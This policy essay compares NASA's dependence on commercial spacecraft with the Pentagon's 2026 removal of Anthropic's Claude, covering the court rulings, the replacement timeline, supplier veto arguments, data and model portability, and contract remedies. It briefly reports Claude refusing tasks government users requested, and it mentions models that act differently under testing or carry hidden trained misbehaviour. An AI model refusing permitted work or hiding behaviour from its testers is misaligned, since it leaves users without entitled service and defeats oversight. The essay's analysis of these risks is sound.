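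On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California court had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version. The D.C. judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term rather than the company's opinions.

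The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws, but they conflict on the government's motive. The fear of future refusals has some basis, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. Lin's point about testing answers part of that fear well, because the department can test a new version and keep the old one if the new one refuses a task. The answer is weaker if the department badly needs the new version's other abilities.

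On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply chain risk. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

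Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies can buy Claude.

If the ruling stands, a company that refuses a contract term will risk much more than the contract. Some developers would probably accept terms they dislike. Others might avoid defence work or spend less on developing special versions of their models for it, as the theory of hold-up predicts.

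### How long the replacement took

Civilian agencies had cut off Claude quickly in February. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One company that used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model within a month. These dates show only how fast agencies could disconnect a model, and some work may have suffered. On 2 March the health department was still asking staff what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

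The Pentagon took longer to stop using Anthropic's products. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all the work on Maven, which had moved months earlier. On 31 August, the department had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 5 October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude in too many systems.

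Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his judgement is not independent. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so this doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

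The Pentagon has not published the cost of the move. Some contractors bore part of it because they had to rebuild products that contained Claude. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any developer can fall behind its rivals.

Some customers could replace the same supplier within weeks, while others needed seven months. The difference probably came from how deeply each customer had built Claude into its systems. A buyer has some control over that, whereas NASA could do little to get a second crew capsule sooner.

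### Who had power over whom

| | Dragon, June 2025 | Claude, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's threat | Cancel SpaceX's contracts | Exclude Anthropic or compel it to supply |
| Company's response | Threatened to withdraw the service | Refused two uses and offered to help with a switch |
| Company's power to stop the existing service | Could stop flying | None over installed models |
| Time to replace the company | Years | Weeks to seven months |
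| Result | Musk backed down and NASA kept buying | The Pentagon removed Claude |

Musk's threat looks more like hold-up, because he tried to use NASA's lack of an alternative to protect his contracts. But he was responding to a threat from Trump, who was also using a public contract as leverage in a private quarrel.

In the Claude dispute, Anthropic could have engaged in hold-up but mostly did not. It asked for no extra money and offered to help the Pentagon leave. Hegseth saw its refusal to accept the Pentagon's wider terms as an attempt to seize a veto over military operations. But the Pentagon had demanded those terms from a company it was already using and backed the demand with threats to the company's other business, which fits the definition of hold-up at least as well as Anthropic's refusal does.

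Each side had several ways to put pressure on the other:

| Means of pressure | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government ends a contract | The company loses that revenue | The government loses the service too |
| Government excludes the company | Contractors must also stop using its products in covered work | Courts can review the decision |
| Government uses a compulsory-priority law | The company must put government orders first | Removing use restrictions this way is untested |
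| Company withdraws the service | The work stops if nobody else can do it | It may breach the contract and lose other business |
| Company refuses new terms | The government must give way or switch | A rival may accept the terms |
| Company builds refusals into its product | The model will not do certain tasks | Testing can reveal the refusals before use |

Exclusion was by far the strongest of these against Anthropic. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of orders could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because defence contractors would also have had to drop it. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage, but even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

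The US government therefore had little influence over Anthropic as a customer. Its influence came from its power to make rules for other companies. The California court made a similar distinction when it classed the orders as acts of a sovereign rather than a buyer. A foreign government that buys the same model has only a customer's influence, because it cannot tell American defence contractors which companies to deal with.

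### Do private suppliers hold a veto?

Hegseth's complaint about a veto resembles the argument for public AI from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which also fears that a contractor could withhold a service because its leaders disagree with the government. Their shared argument has five premises:

1. Some public functions need a service that only a few companies provide.
2. The government cannot replace a supplier before the function suffers.
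3. A supplier can refuse or withdraw the service for its own reasons.
4. The power to stop a public function in this way is a veto over it.
5. Only people who answer to the public should hold such a veto.

It follows that private suppliers have power they should not have.

One objection to premise 1 is that the AI service is often just a convenience. Analysts sorted intelligence before Claude existed, whereas astronauts cannot reach the station without a spacecraft. The objection will weaken if agencies cut the staff who could do the work without AI.

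A buyer can shorten replacement time by keeping a second model ready, but Premise 2 treats that time as fixed. This objection is good for AI but poor for crew capsules, because NASA paid for a second capsule and still has only one that works.

Contracts and courts restrict what a supplier can do under premise 3, but often too slowly to help. If SpaceX had grounded Dragon, damages awarded two years later would not have brought the crew home.

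Premise 4 is wrong because a company can refuse to take part in something without preventing it. A printer who turns down a ministry's leaflet does not stop the ministry from publishing it if other printers will take the job. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to seek another supplier for the two prohibited uses.

As for premise 5, a private refusal can protect the public, as when a telephone company rejects the state's illegal request to tap its customers' calls. But the power to refuse can also serve an owner's private interests, as Musk's threat did, and voters cannot remove the owner of a company. If it acts, a legislature is a better place to set lasting limits on surveillance or weapons.

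The argument depends most on premise 2. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise letters and could switch to an equally good one in a day. If the supplier forbids a use the office wants, the office changes supplier and loses almost nothing. The supplier has no veto, and the government needs no penalty beyond taking its business elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If those vendors' models had been ready for the same classified work, the department could simply have switched.

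Now suppose the office could still switch developers in a day, but every developer forbade the same use. The office could easily replace any one company for permitted work, but it would have no supplier for the prohibited work. Having eight suppliers would not change this, much as a second cargo craft gives no protection against a rocket failure when both craft fly on the same rocket. Together, the companies would hold something close to a veto over that use, even if none had any power alone.

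Whether that would be objectionable depends on why the limits match. If every developer finds that its models misidentify targets too often, the obstacle is the technology, and a public laboratory would face it too. If the law forbids the use, the companies are only following it. The veto argument is most convincing if developers choose the same limits for reasons of principle or reputation that the legislature does not share. Even then, the government could try to build its own system or pass a law requiring developers to supply it, though either would take time.

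The Pentagon is pushing AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". If every supplier agrees, no company can block a legal use through its contract, and the law becomes the main restraint. Gaps in surveillance law would then matter more, because fewer people outside the government could refuse.

The first half of premise 4 partly applies to AI. Governments come to depend on AI suppliers once they build a model into their work, and the Pentagon became dependent within about two years. But the Pentagon could replace Claude in months because rival models already existed, while NASA still has no American alternative to Dragon for its crews. The US government also has powers over its domestic suppliers that can outweigh its dependence on them. Governments that buy from abroad lack those powers, so a supplier's refusal is a greater risk for them.

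## Return limits: what the customer can bring back and keep

A customer that drops a supplier may have to leave some of its own work behind. According to Premise 4 of the argument from precedent, the government becomes dependent and also loses functions that the contract did not price. For NASA, the function at risk was bringing cargo back to Earth.

Return capacity is what a customer can take back from a supplier and keep using without that supplier. A legal right alone is not enough, since an agency may legally own a customised model but be unable to run it because the only copy is on the supplier's machines.

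### What NASA could bring home

The Shuttle's cargo bay was about 18 metres long and 4.6 metres wide, and the vehicle could land on a runway with roughly 14 tonnes inside. It could bring back a whole satellite or a large piece of station equipment. None of its successors comes close. The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit gives these limits for each CRS-2 flight:

| | Returned downmass | Disposed downmass | Share returned |
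|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | None | 3,754 kg | 0% |
| Dream Chaser | 1,750 kg | 3,250 kg | 35% |
| Dragon | 2,507 kg | 800 kg | 76% |

Cygnus burns up completely. Dream Chaser would land with the cargo in its winged body, while the module attached behind it burned up. Dragon brings back the cargo in its capsule and discards an external section called the trunk.

Three Dragon flights a year, about the number NASA assumed when it compared bids, could return some 7,500 kg, around half of one full Shuttle load. This comparison overstates the loss for small samples, since NASA rarely needed to fill the Shuttle for the trip home, but understates it for objects too large to fit through the door, which Dragon cannot return at all.

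Under CRS-2, SpaceX's cargo capsule had a smaller hatch. SpaceX offered both its original Dragon and the newer Dragon 2, and NASA chose Dragon 2 because it cost less to integrate and less per flight. But the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that spacesuits and large cargo bags could not fit through Dragon 2's docking hatch. SpaceX proposed carrying only the suit parts that fit and unpacking large bags inside the capsule, which would take more of the crew's time.

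Many experiments need no return flight, because the crew can send measurements and pictures to Earth by radio. Return matters when scientists need the object itself. Blood, tissue and crystals may require laboratory instruments the station lacks, and some samples spoil quickly. Engineers want a failed pump back so they can open it, find out why it failed and check whether the spares have the same flaw. They may also be able to repair it and fly it again.

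Disposal is useful too, since rubbish takes up space the crew needs. NASA officials told the auditors that both kinds of downmass were critical to the station. But return and disposal are very different services, and NASA did not always price them differently.

### How NASA priced the return trip

From the start, COTS let companies propose craft that could not return cargo, and Orbital developed one. When NASA compared prices for CRS-1, it separated cargo returned to Earth from cargo that burned up on reentry. It dropped that distinction for CRS-2, so companies got no extra credit in the price comparison for returning cargo safely.

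Officials made the change because companies could meet the CRS-2 requirements with different kinds of mission, and NASA did not require any of them to offer return. NASA therefore considered return under "mission suitability", a technical score out of 1,000. SpaceX scored 922, Orbital 880 and Sierra Nevada 879. Orbital finished a point ahead of Sierra Nevada even though Orbital's craft could bring back nothing and Sierra Nevada's could bring back 1,750 kg. The score covered many other qualities, so it doesn't show how much weight NASA gave to return.

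The omission could have limited NASA's ability to return cargo. Price made up about half of the evaluation, and Orbital had the lowest evaluated price, followed by Sierra Nevada. If NASA had chosen just the two cheapest bids, its only CRS-2 craft able to return cargo would have been Dream Chaser, which has yet to fly. It instead selected all three companies, and the auditors concluded that the pricing method had not materially affected the awards.

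Dream Chaser was also supposed to give NASA a second way to bring cargo back from the station, but it lost its guaranteed flights in 2025, and Wall (2025) suggested in *Will the ISS get another space plane visit* that the station may never receive another space plane. Dragon remains the only cargo craft that can return bulky items intact. Dragon's unique ability also weakened competition, because NASA could cite a return service that no other company offered as grounds for ordering a flight without inviting other bids.

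The record therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 4 makes. NASA lost the ability to bring bulky cargo back to Earth when it retired the Shuttle, and a commercial supplier restored it the following year. Leaving return out of the price comparison gave NASA less reason to notice how much it depended on one company for this service, but did not cause NASA to lose it again.

### The objection from copying

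The strongest objection to applying this lesson to AI is that digital results cost almost nothing to return. A capsule that brings cargo home needs a heat shield, parachutes and a recovery team, and the equipment reduces how much it can carry. An agency can copy a million summarised letters without any of this, and the copies are as good as the originals.

The objection is correct about results, but the station's crew could also return results easily, by sending data over the radio. NASA needed a capsule to bring back the objects that had produced the data or would yield more of it on Earth. The nearest equivalent in AI is the model. If a benefits office finds that its model wrongly rejected some claims, the saved letters show what happened in those cases. But investigators need to run the same version of the model again to learn how it would have treated slightly different claims, just as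 engineers need the failed pump.

A model is also a file, and even a very large one is easy to move. If a model has a trillion numbers and each takes up one byte, its weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, the transfer would take:

8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The developer of a closed model owns it and can withhold the weights from customers. The developer worries that a copy might leak, and a customer with its own copy has less reason to keep paying. Because ownership and contracts limit what the customer can keep, an agency can bargain for the weights, which the developer could hand over on the day it agreed to. NASA could not have recovered a sample from Cygnus by renegotiating, because the spacecraft's design prevented it. An agency's bargaining position is best before it has built its work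 around the model, while it can still choose another supplier.

### The federal rules

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It directs agencies to pay careful attention to data portability (the ability to move data to another system) and long-term interoperability (the ability of systems to work together). According to JD Supra, the memorandum recommends that agencies ask bidders for terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and clear pricing.

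GSA, the federal purchasing agency, then wrote a standard clause for contracts involving large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version that autumn, effective 19 October. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

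GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), sets out in detail what the agency wanted customers to keep. The draft was never in force, and GSA changed several of its terms after suppliers objected.

### Data, logs and reasoning

An agency's own data and the model's answers are the easiest things to take away. The March draft made both the government's property. Suppliers would have had to provide tools for exporting them in open formats, including conversation histories and uploaded documents, and to preserve the links between records so that another system could rebuild them. Without those links, an agency might recover 50,000 letters but be unable to match them to their senders.

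According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA kept a broad definition in June that covers everything the government submitted to the model and everything the model generated under the contract. The final version excludes the supplier's own reference material and other companies' proprietary data. An agency that uses AI for legal research might therefore keep the memo it received but lose access to the commercial database the memo drew on.

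Data can also stay with a supplier after the customer has left. National Law Review notes that OMB wants contracts to prevent suppliers from training AI on government data without the agency's explicit consent. The March draft went further and required suppliers to delete the data, including backups, when the contract ended and certify the deletion. Deletion protects privacy, but the agency has to check that its export is complete beforehand, because it can't repeat the export after the data is deleted.

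The customer's claim to logs is less certain. The March draft counted logs as government data, except for technical measurements, such as processing times, that contained no government information. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information", leaving room for argument about which logs a customer can claim. The clause also recognises that usage records can reveal an agency's priorities or methods even when they contain none of its documents.

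Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The March draft asked for little more than a summary covering the main decision points, which model had handled the request and why, and the sources consulted, with links and relevant excerpts. This would help an official check whether a cited rule exists, but it would not give an investigator the full record. Even a full record may be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

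After a security incident, suppliers would have had to preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. An appeal against a benefits decision can easily take longer, so an agency that expects appeals should copy its logs as it goes rather than rely on the supplier to keep them.

### Tuned models, prompts and memory

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job. A benefits office might use several thousand past claims, each with the correct decision, to teach a general model the office's rules. This produces either a new set of weights or an adapter, which is a small set of additional numbers that works only with the original model.

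Under the March draft, the government would have owned the customised model, and the supplier could not have used it for anyone else. The supplier would have kept the base model. The June proposal still covered government ownership of custom developments, according to OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*.

Ownership of this kind is worth less than it appears, because the agency could have been left unable to run its custom model after the contract ended. The March draft required open formats for custom work, but the export tools it described were for data and content, and it did not clearly require a supplier to hand over a tuned model's weights. A full set of weights would include the base model, which the supplier owned. An adapter would be easier to hand over, but the agency could not use it without the base model. The supplier did have to delete the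 custom model from its systems when the contract ended, so the agency could have stopped the supplier from reusing it.

The examples used for tuning are more useful to keep, because an agency can train another model on them, although the result will behave somewhat differently. The agency can also keep its tests. The March draft treated any benchmarks the government developed as government data and did not require the government to show them to the supplier. A good set of tests may be the most valuable thing an agency keeps, because the agency can use it to check quickly whether a replacement can do the job.

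Prompts are text, and so is much of what an AI agent stores in its memory, such as notes on earlier tasks. The March draft covered system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and the agency's knowledge bases. An agency can move all of this to another model, but it may not work as well there. Staff often adjust prompts to suit one model. Some memory systems also index documents as long lists of numbers produced by a particular model, and a different model cannot use them. The agency can build a new index only if it has kept the original documents.

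### Retired models and expired leases

Developers regularly withdraw old models to free computing power for new ones. A customer that buys access to a model keeps nothing when the developer withdraws it. The March draft offered the government an "irrevocable" licence, but only for the duration of the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the June version tied the licence to the work defined in the contract or order. Such a licence stops the supplier from cancelling the government's rights early, but it does not preserve a particular model after the work ends.

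The March draft also would not have required suppliers to keep a model running throughout the contract. It asked them to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a replacement before withdrawing the old version. The two would overlap for 30 days for a major change and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time to run automated tests, but probably too little to retrain staff or fix a serious fault.

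An agency is better placed if the supplier has installed the model on machines the agency controls. The Pentagon, for example, could have kept using its installed copies of Claude for as long as its contract allowed, though it would have had no right to keep the model permanently.

With rented compute, by contrast, the agency can take its data, its software and any weights it has a right to hold when the lease ends. Moving them may take planning, since a petabyte of data, a thousand times the size of the model in the earlier example, would need about nine days over the same connection. The agency leaves with complete copies but cannot run anything until it finds other machines.

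### Eighteen months of work on a closed model

A harder test is an agency that spends 18 months adapting a closed model to assess benefits claims, only for the developer to withdraw the model soon afterwards. The work might divide as follows:

| Work | Time | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and correcting 20,000 past claims | 6 months | All of it |
| Tuning the model and writing prompts | 3 months | The prompts, which may need rewriting |
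| Running the model alongside staff and comparing decisions | 9 months | The claims and the staff's decisions |

The agency loses the tuned model and most of its evidence that the system works. Nine months of good results show that the old model was reliable, but they are little evidence that its replacement will be.

Repeating the tuning and the comparison at the same pace would take the agency another 12 months. It could save much of that time by running the stored claims through the new model, which might take days. But this would not test how staff respond to the new model's mistakes, such as whether they notice a wrong decision that the model explains confidently. The agency would still need some live testing, and a 30-day overlap would leave little time for it.

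NASA faced a milder version of this problem when SpaceX replaced the first Dragon. The new cargo capsule needed its own certification, but it shared much of its design with the astronaut version, so NASA could reuse a substantial part of its earlier safety reviews. An agency buying AI cannot reuse its evidence as easily, because changes to a model are hard to trace.

The agency would probably pay for the repeated work. Will reported that the final GSA clause makes contractors liable for decommissioning costs when the government ends a contract for cause, but caps that liability at 25% of the affected order. Withdrawing a model after proper notice may not be a breach.

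A good counterargument is that the agency may not miss the old model. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in 18 months. A new model might handle claims better without tuning than the old one did with tuning. That could be enough for an office that only summarises letters, because staff can check a summary against the letter.

An office that decides claims has to show that a new model is accurate and fair for that work before relying on it, however capable the model is in general. The office also has to defend its past decisions. A claimant who appeals two years later may ask whether the old model would have decided differently if one detail had changed. The office can't test that without the old model, even if it has kept its records.

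### Open weights as a fallback

If the agency had tuned an open-weight model instead, the developer could not have withdrawn it. The agency would have the tuned weights and could run them on any suitable machines and re-examine old decisions years later. It would also have to pay for the compute, protect the system from attack and employ people who can fix it.

The usual argument against relying on open weights is that they trail the best closed models. The strongest are Chinese and some months behind.

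Open models' lag of some months behind the frontier matters much less for the agency than it does in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newest model. The model the agency started with, and is now losing, is at least 18 months old. If the best open models trail the frontier by less than that, they are already more capable in general than the agency's model, though the agency would have to confirm this on its own claims.

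Federal rules may be a bigger obstacle than capability. The March draft required American AI systems. GSA had dropped that requirement by June, but Venable notes that the clause still included provisions against foreign government control and against models developed or operated by an adversary government. A private Chinese developer is not a government, but a contractor might struggle to show that China's government has no control over it.

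The final clause exempts contractors from passing on the foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Models released with weights alone do not get this exemption, as Will reported. The distinction makes some sense, because someone could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and its weights would not readily reveal this. Running the model on government machines keeps the data in-house but does not rule out such hidden behavior.

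The most capable fallback may therefore be one a US agency cannot easily buy. An American open-weight model would avoid this problem but might be less capable. Either way, the fallback is useful only if the agency has tuned and tested it before the closed model becomes unavailable. This takes much less work if the agency has kept its training examples and tests, since creating them is the slowest part.

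Agencies can also repeat the pricing omission of CRS-2. An evaluation that compares only the cost of using each model gives no credit to a supplier that lets the customer keep it. Suppose that one company offers access to a closed model for $4 million a year, and another offers an equally good model, with weights the agency may keep, for $4.5 million. Over three years the second costs $1.5 million more. If a withdrawal would cost the agency $3 million with the closed model and $0.5 million with the other, the right to keep the weights saves $2.5 million when it is needed. The more expensive offer is then the better one if the chance of withdrawal is above:

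$1.5 million ÷ $2.5 million = 60%

Many agencies would judge the risk lower than that and reasonably choose the closed model. But they would know what they were giving up, and a bidder would have a reason to offer better terms.

The second half of premise 4 only partly applies to AI. It doesn't hold for data and results, which an agency can copy cheaply if its contract allows, or for rented compute, because the agency can move its work to other machines. It does hold for closed models, because an agency that tunes and tests one can lose both the model and much of the evidence that it works. Unlike the limit on Dragon's cargo, this limit comes from the terms of sale, so a government can change it by paying for a model it is allowed to keep.

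## Contract terms that could limit dependence, and other precedents for them

Before signing a contract, an agency can use its bargaining power to get terms that make any one supplier easier to replace. NASA tested two such terms in its cargo contracts, a guaranteed minimum order and a clause allowing new companies to enter. Most of the other terms have better precedents in how the United States launches military satellites, borrows airliners in a crisis and runs its national laboratories.

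### A guarantee for the second supplier

Under a minimum guarantee, the government buys a set amount from a second supplier each year, even if the first is better or cheaper, so that it has a working backup when the first fails. NASA's guarantee in CRS-2 covered most of the planned flights, which left the companies little to compete for.

The way the U.S. military buys satellite launches is a closer match to what an AI buyer needs. The U.S. Code makes it national policy to keep available at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can each carry any national security satellite, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress funds a launch programme to meet that requirement. Because the military buys launches rather than owning the rockets, it sustains two suppliers by dividing its orders. In 2020 it planned to give about 60% of the next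 five years' orders to United Launch Alliance and 40% to SpaceX.

This policy is stricter than CRS-2 because it applies to rockets as well as companies. Two cargo craft that both launch on Falcon 9 would not satisfy it. An AI version might require two models that come from different developers, run in separate clouds, and have each passed the agency's tests for every essential task.

The law promises two launchers only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it could not keep Vulcan in service throughout 2026.

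A guarantee costs money because the agency sends some work to a supplier it would not otherwise have chosen. The main objection is that a large AI developer, unlike a rocket company, doesn't need the help. Even so, $20 million a year could pay for engineers to install a second model on a classified network and keep it up to date. An agency should therefore pay for the second model to be kept ready for use, and stop paying if the model fails its tests or the promised computing capacity is missing.

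Congress often allows the military to commit to purchases several years ahead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, would allow this for destroyers and F-35 fighters. AI models change too quickly for an agency to commit to one years ahead, but it could guarantee a sum of money for several years and choose the model again each year.

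### An entry clause that newcomers can use

Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that the Pentagon wants to extend its $9 billion cloud computing arrangement beyond the four largest providers, a plan similar to the on-ramp clause in NASA's cargo contracts.

Interest in newcomers can also rise suddenly. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small defence AI companies began getting calls from generals and wealthy investors after the Pentagon removed Anthropic. By then the department already needed a replacement. With a working entry clause, it could have tested some of these companies beforehand.

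Permission to join a contract is of little use if security approval takes a year. A draft section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from May 2026, would direct the Pentagon to create a standard process for bringing in suppliers and models. The aim is to deploy new AI systems within 30 days of their public release. Staff could reuse earlier security approvals. The department would also measure how long each stage takes and report to Congress every year through 2030.

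The draft covers shared platforms that serve many parts of the department, so it would not help with a model built into a single weapon or programme. Thirty days is also very little time to look for dangerous behaviour in a model that may act differently during tests. A sensible compromise would be to admit new models quickly for low-risk work, such as summarising public documents, and test them for longer before giving them access to anything important.

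Each new company adds to the cost of security reviews and contract management. It may also use the same cloud provider as a company already on the contract.

### A price for what the agency can keep

An agency can avoid NASA's pricing omission in CRS-2 by including the cost of leaving each supplier when it compares bids:

comparison price = bid + (chance of having to leave × cost of leaving)

The cost of leaving a supplier would include new software, staff training, repeated tests and any work that stops during the switch. A supplier could lower its comparison price by letting the agency keep a tuned model, or by promising a long overlap before it withdraws an old model.

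The weak point is that the chance of having to leave a supplier is a guess, so an official who preferred one bidder could choose a figure that made it win. Publishing the figure before bids arrive would prevent this, but would not make the guess more accurate. Suppliers would also charge for the rights they gave up, so the winning bid would often be higher.

Congress is considering a general rule about what the government can keep. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the defence bill as they stood in July. Both would make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights usually let the government share technical material with other contractors for public work, but not for commercial sale. They could let a new contractor take over a tuned model where the old one stopped. But the Senate version does not settle how the rights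 would apply to subcontractors or to commercial suppliers, which include frontier developers.

Paying for development does not guarantee such rights. The Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and command platform, was developed with public money, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) treats this as a more basic dependence than reliance on any particular model. The Pentagon could replace Claude inside Maven within months, but replacing Maven would mean moving the data and tools that many operations rely on.

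The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets some exit terms for cloud contracts. Customers can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. A ministry has these rights without negotiating them, but they cover its own data and not the supplier's model.

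### Weights held by a third party

Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A government could ask for the same arrangement with a model's weights. It might work like this:

1. The developer deposits an encrypted copy of the weights, together with the software and instructions needed to run them.
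2. The holder runs the agency's tests on the deposited copy to check that it works.
3. The contract lists the events that trigger release, such as bankruptcy or 30 days without service.
4. After release, the agency may run the model for its existing work for a fixed period. It may not sell the weights or use them to build a rival model.
5. The developer replaces the deposit whenever the agency moves to a new version.

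Escrow would protect an agency that had spent months adapting a closed model, and would let it re-examine past decisions. American bankruptcy law already lets customers keep certain licensed rights when a bankrupt supplier abandons a contract, and that protection extends to related escrow agreements. This protection would probably cover model weights, though that is largely untested.

Developers would worry about theft, since each extra copy gives spies another target. One precaution would be to split the decryption key among the developer, the holder and an arbitrator, so that any two could unlock the weights but none could do so alone. Existing law directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. That guidance could set a minimum security standard for the holder.

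The agency would pay for secure storage, testing and the developer's added risk. It would also need machines and skilled staff at short notice. A dispute over whether a release event had occurred could outlast the outage, so the contract should name an arbitrator who must decide within days.

Weight escrow would have done little in the disputes of 2026. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and wanted permission for two more uses. An American export order could stop an escrow holder from releasing weights to a foreign government. To avoid that, the government would need the copy on its own soil before any dispute began, and Washington might refuse to allow it. A developer might also withdraw a model because it had proved dangerous, so the contract should not let a safety withdrawal trigger the release of the weights. No government seems to have adopted weight escrow for a frontier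 model.

### Rehearsed switching

An agency rehearses a switch by moving real work to its second model before it has to. The Pentagon might have replaced Claude faster if it had already known which of its systems contained the model.

An agency could build up to a full rehearsal in stages. It would first run stored cases through the second model and compare the answers. It would then send that model a small share of live work, perhaps 5%. Finally, it would disconnect the main model for a day without warning staff. The last stage is the most useful because it reveals forgotten connections, such as a spreadsheet that sends requests to the main supplier every night.

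Rehearsals take staff time and may worsen that day's results. They also cannot reproduce the rush of other customers to the same supplier during a real outage. An agency could partly address this problem by paying the second supplier to demonstrate that it can handle the full load.

Better records of these tests would also help settle arguments. Emil Michael told Vincent that the move away from Anthropic had "been great", while Toh and Mullins say it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement. Published results from both models on the same tasks would be better evidence than either statement.

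Two provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, could help agencies practise switching, though neither requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act directs the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The act also orders a task force to create isolated computing environments for AI experiments, which would be a safe place for the early stages of a rehearsal.

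### Borrowing compute in an emergency

An agency with two models ready may still find no computing capacity free to run them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access in advance. Defense One (2025) quotes the plan's aim to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency and reports that the plan "grants" this access, but the plan could only recommend it. MeriTalk more accurately describes the recommendation as a call for formal agreements with cloud providers and other companies.

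The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any agreement of the kind the plan recommended. There is nothing on emergency compute in the Congressional Research Service's account of selected AI provisions in the 2026 act, or in the AI sections that the House subcommittee drafted for 2027.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is an example of how such agreements could work. American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies, and in return they can compete for its peacetime transport business, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The military also rehearses, including in a readiness exercise in November 2017.

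We Are The Mighty's *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* reports that an airline in the international section must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft, with four flight crews for each one. The military guaranteed the airlines $418 million of business in 2005. By August 2021, 24 airlines had pledged 450 aircraft. That month the Pentagon called up 18 of those aircraft to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan.

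The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* explains that the Department of Transportation manages airlines' participation in the air fleet, while a military command has the separate power to activate it. It also discusses the Defense Production Act, under which the government can require companies to put its orders first. Unlike that law, the air fleet relies on an agreement made before the emergency, so each airline knows what it may have to provide and the military knows what it will get.

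For AI, cloud companies could promise to hand over a share of their chips in stages. The equivalent of the four crews would be engineers with security clearances and machines already approved for sensitive work. Without these, the Pentagon might gain thousands of chips that it could not lawfully use for classified information. It would also need AI models and the right to run them on those chips.

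The Civil Reserve Air Fleet's approach may not transfer easily to other fields. Chenoweth (1990), in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, presented it as an example for military use of commercial space systems but left open whether its solutions would work for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008) found that the arrangement benefited both the military and the airlines, but warned that their interests could diverge as circumstances changed.

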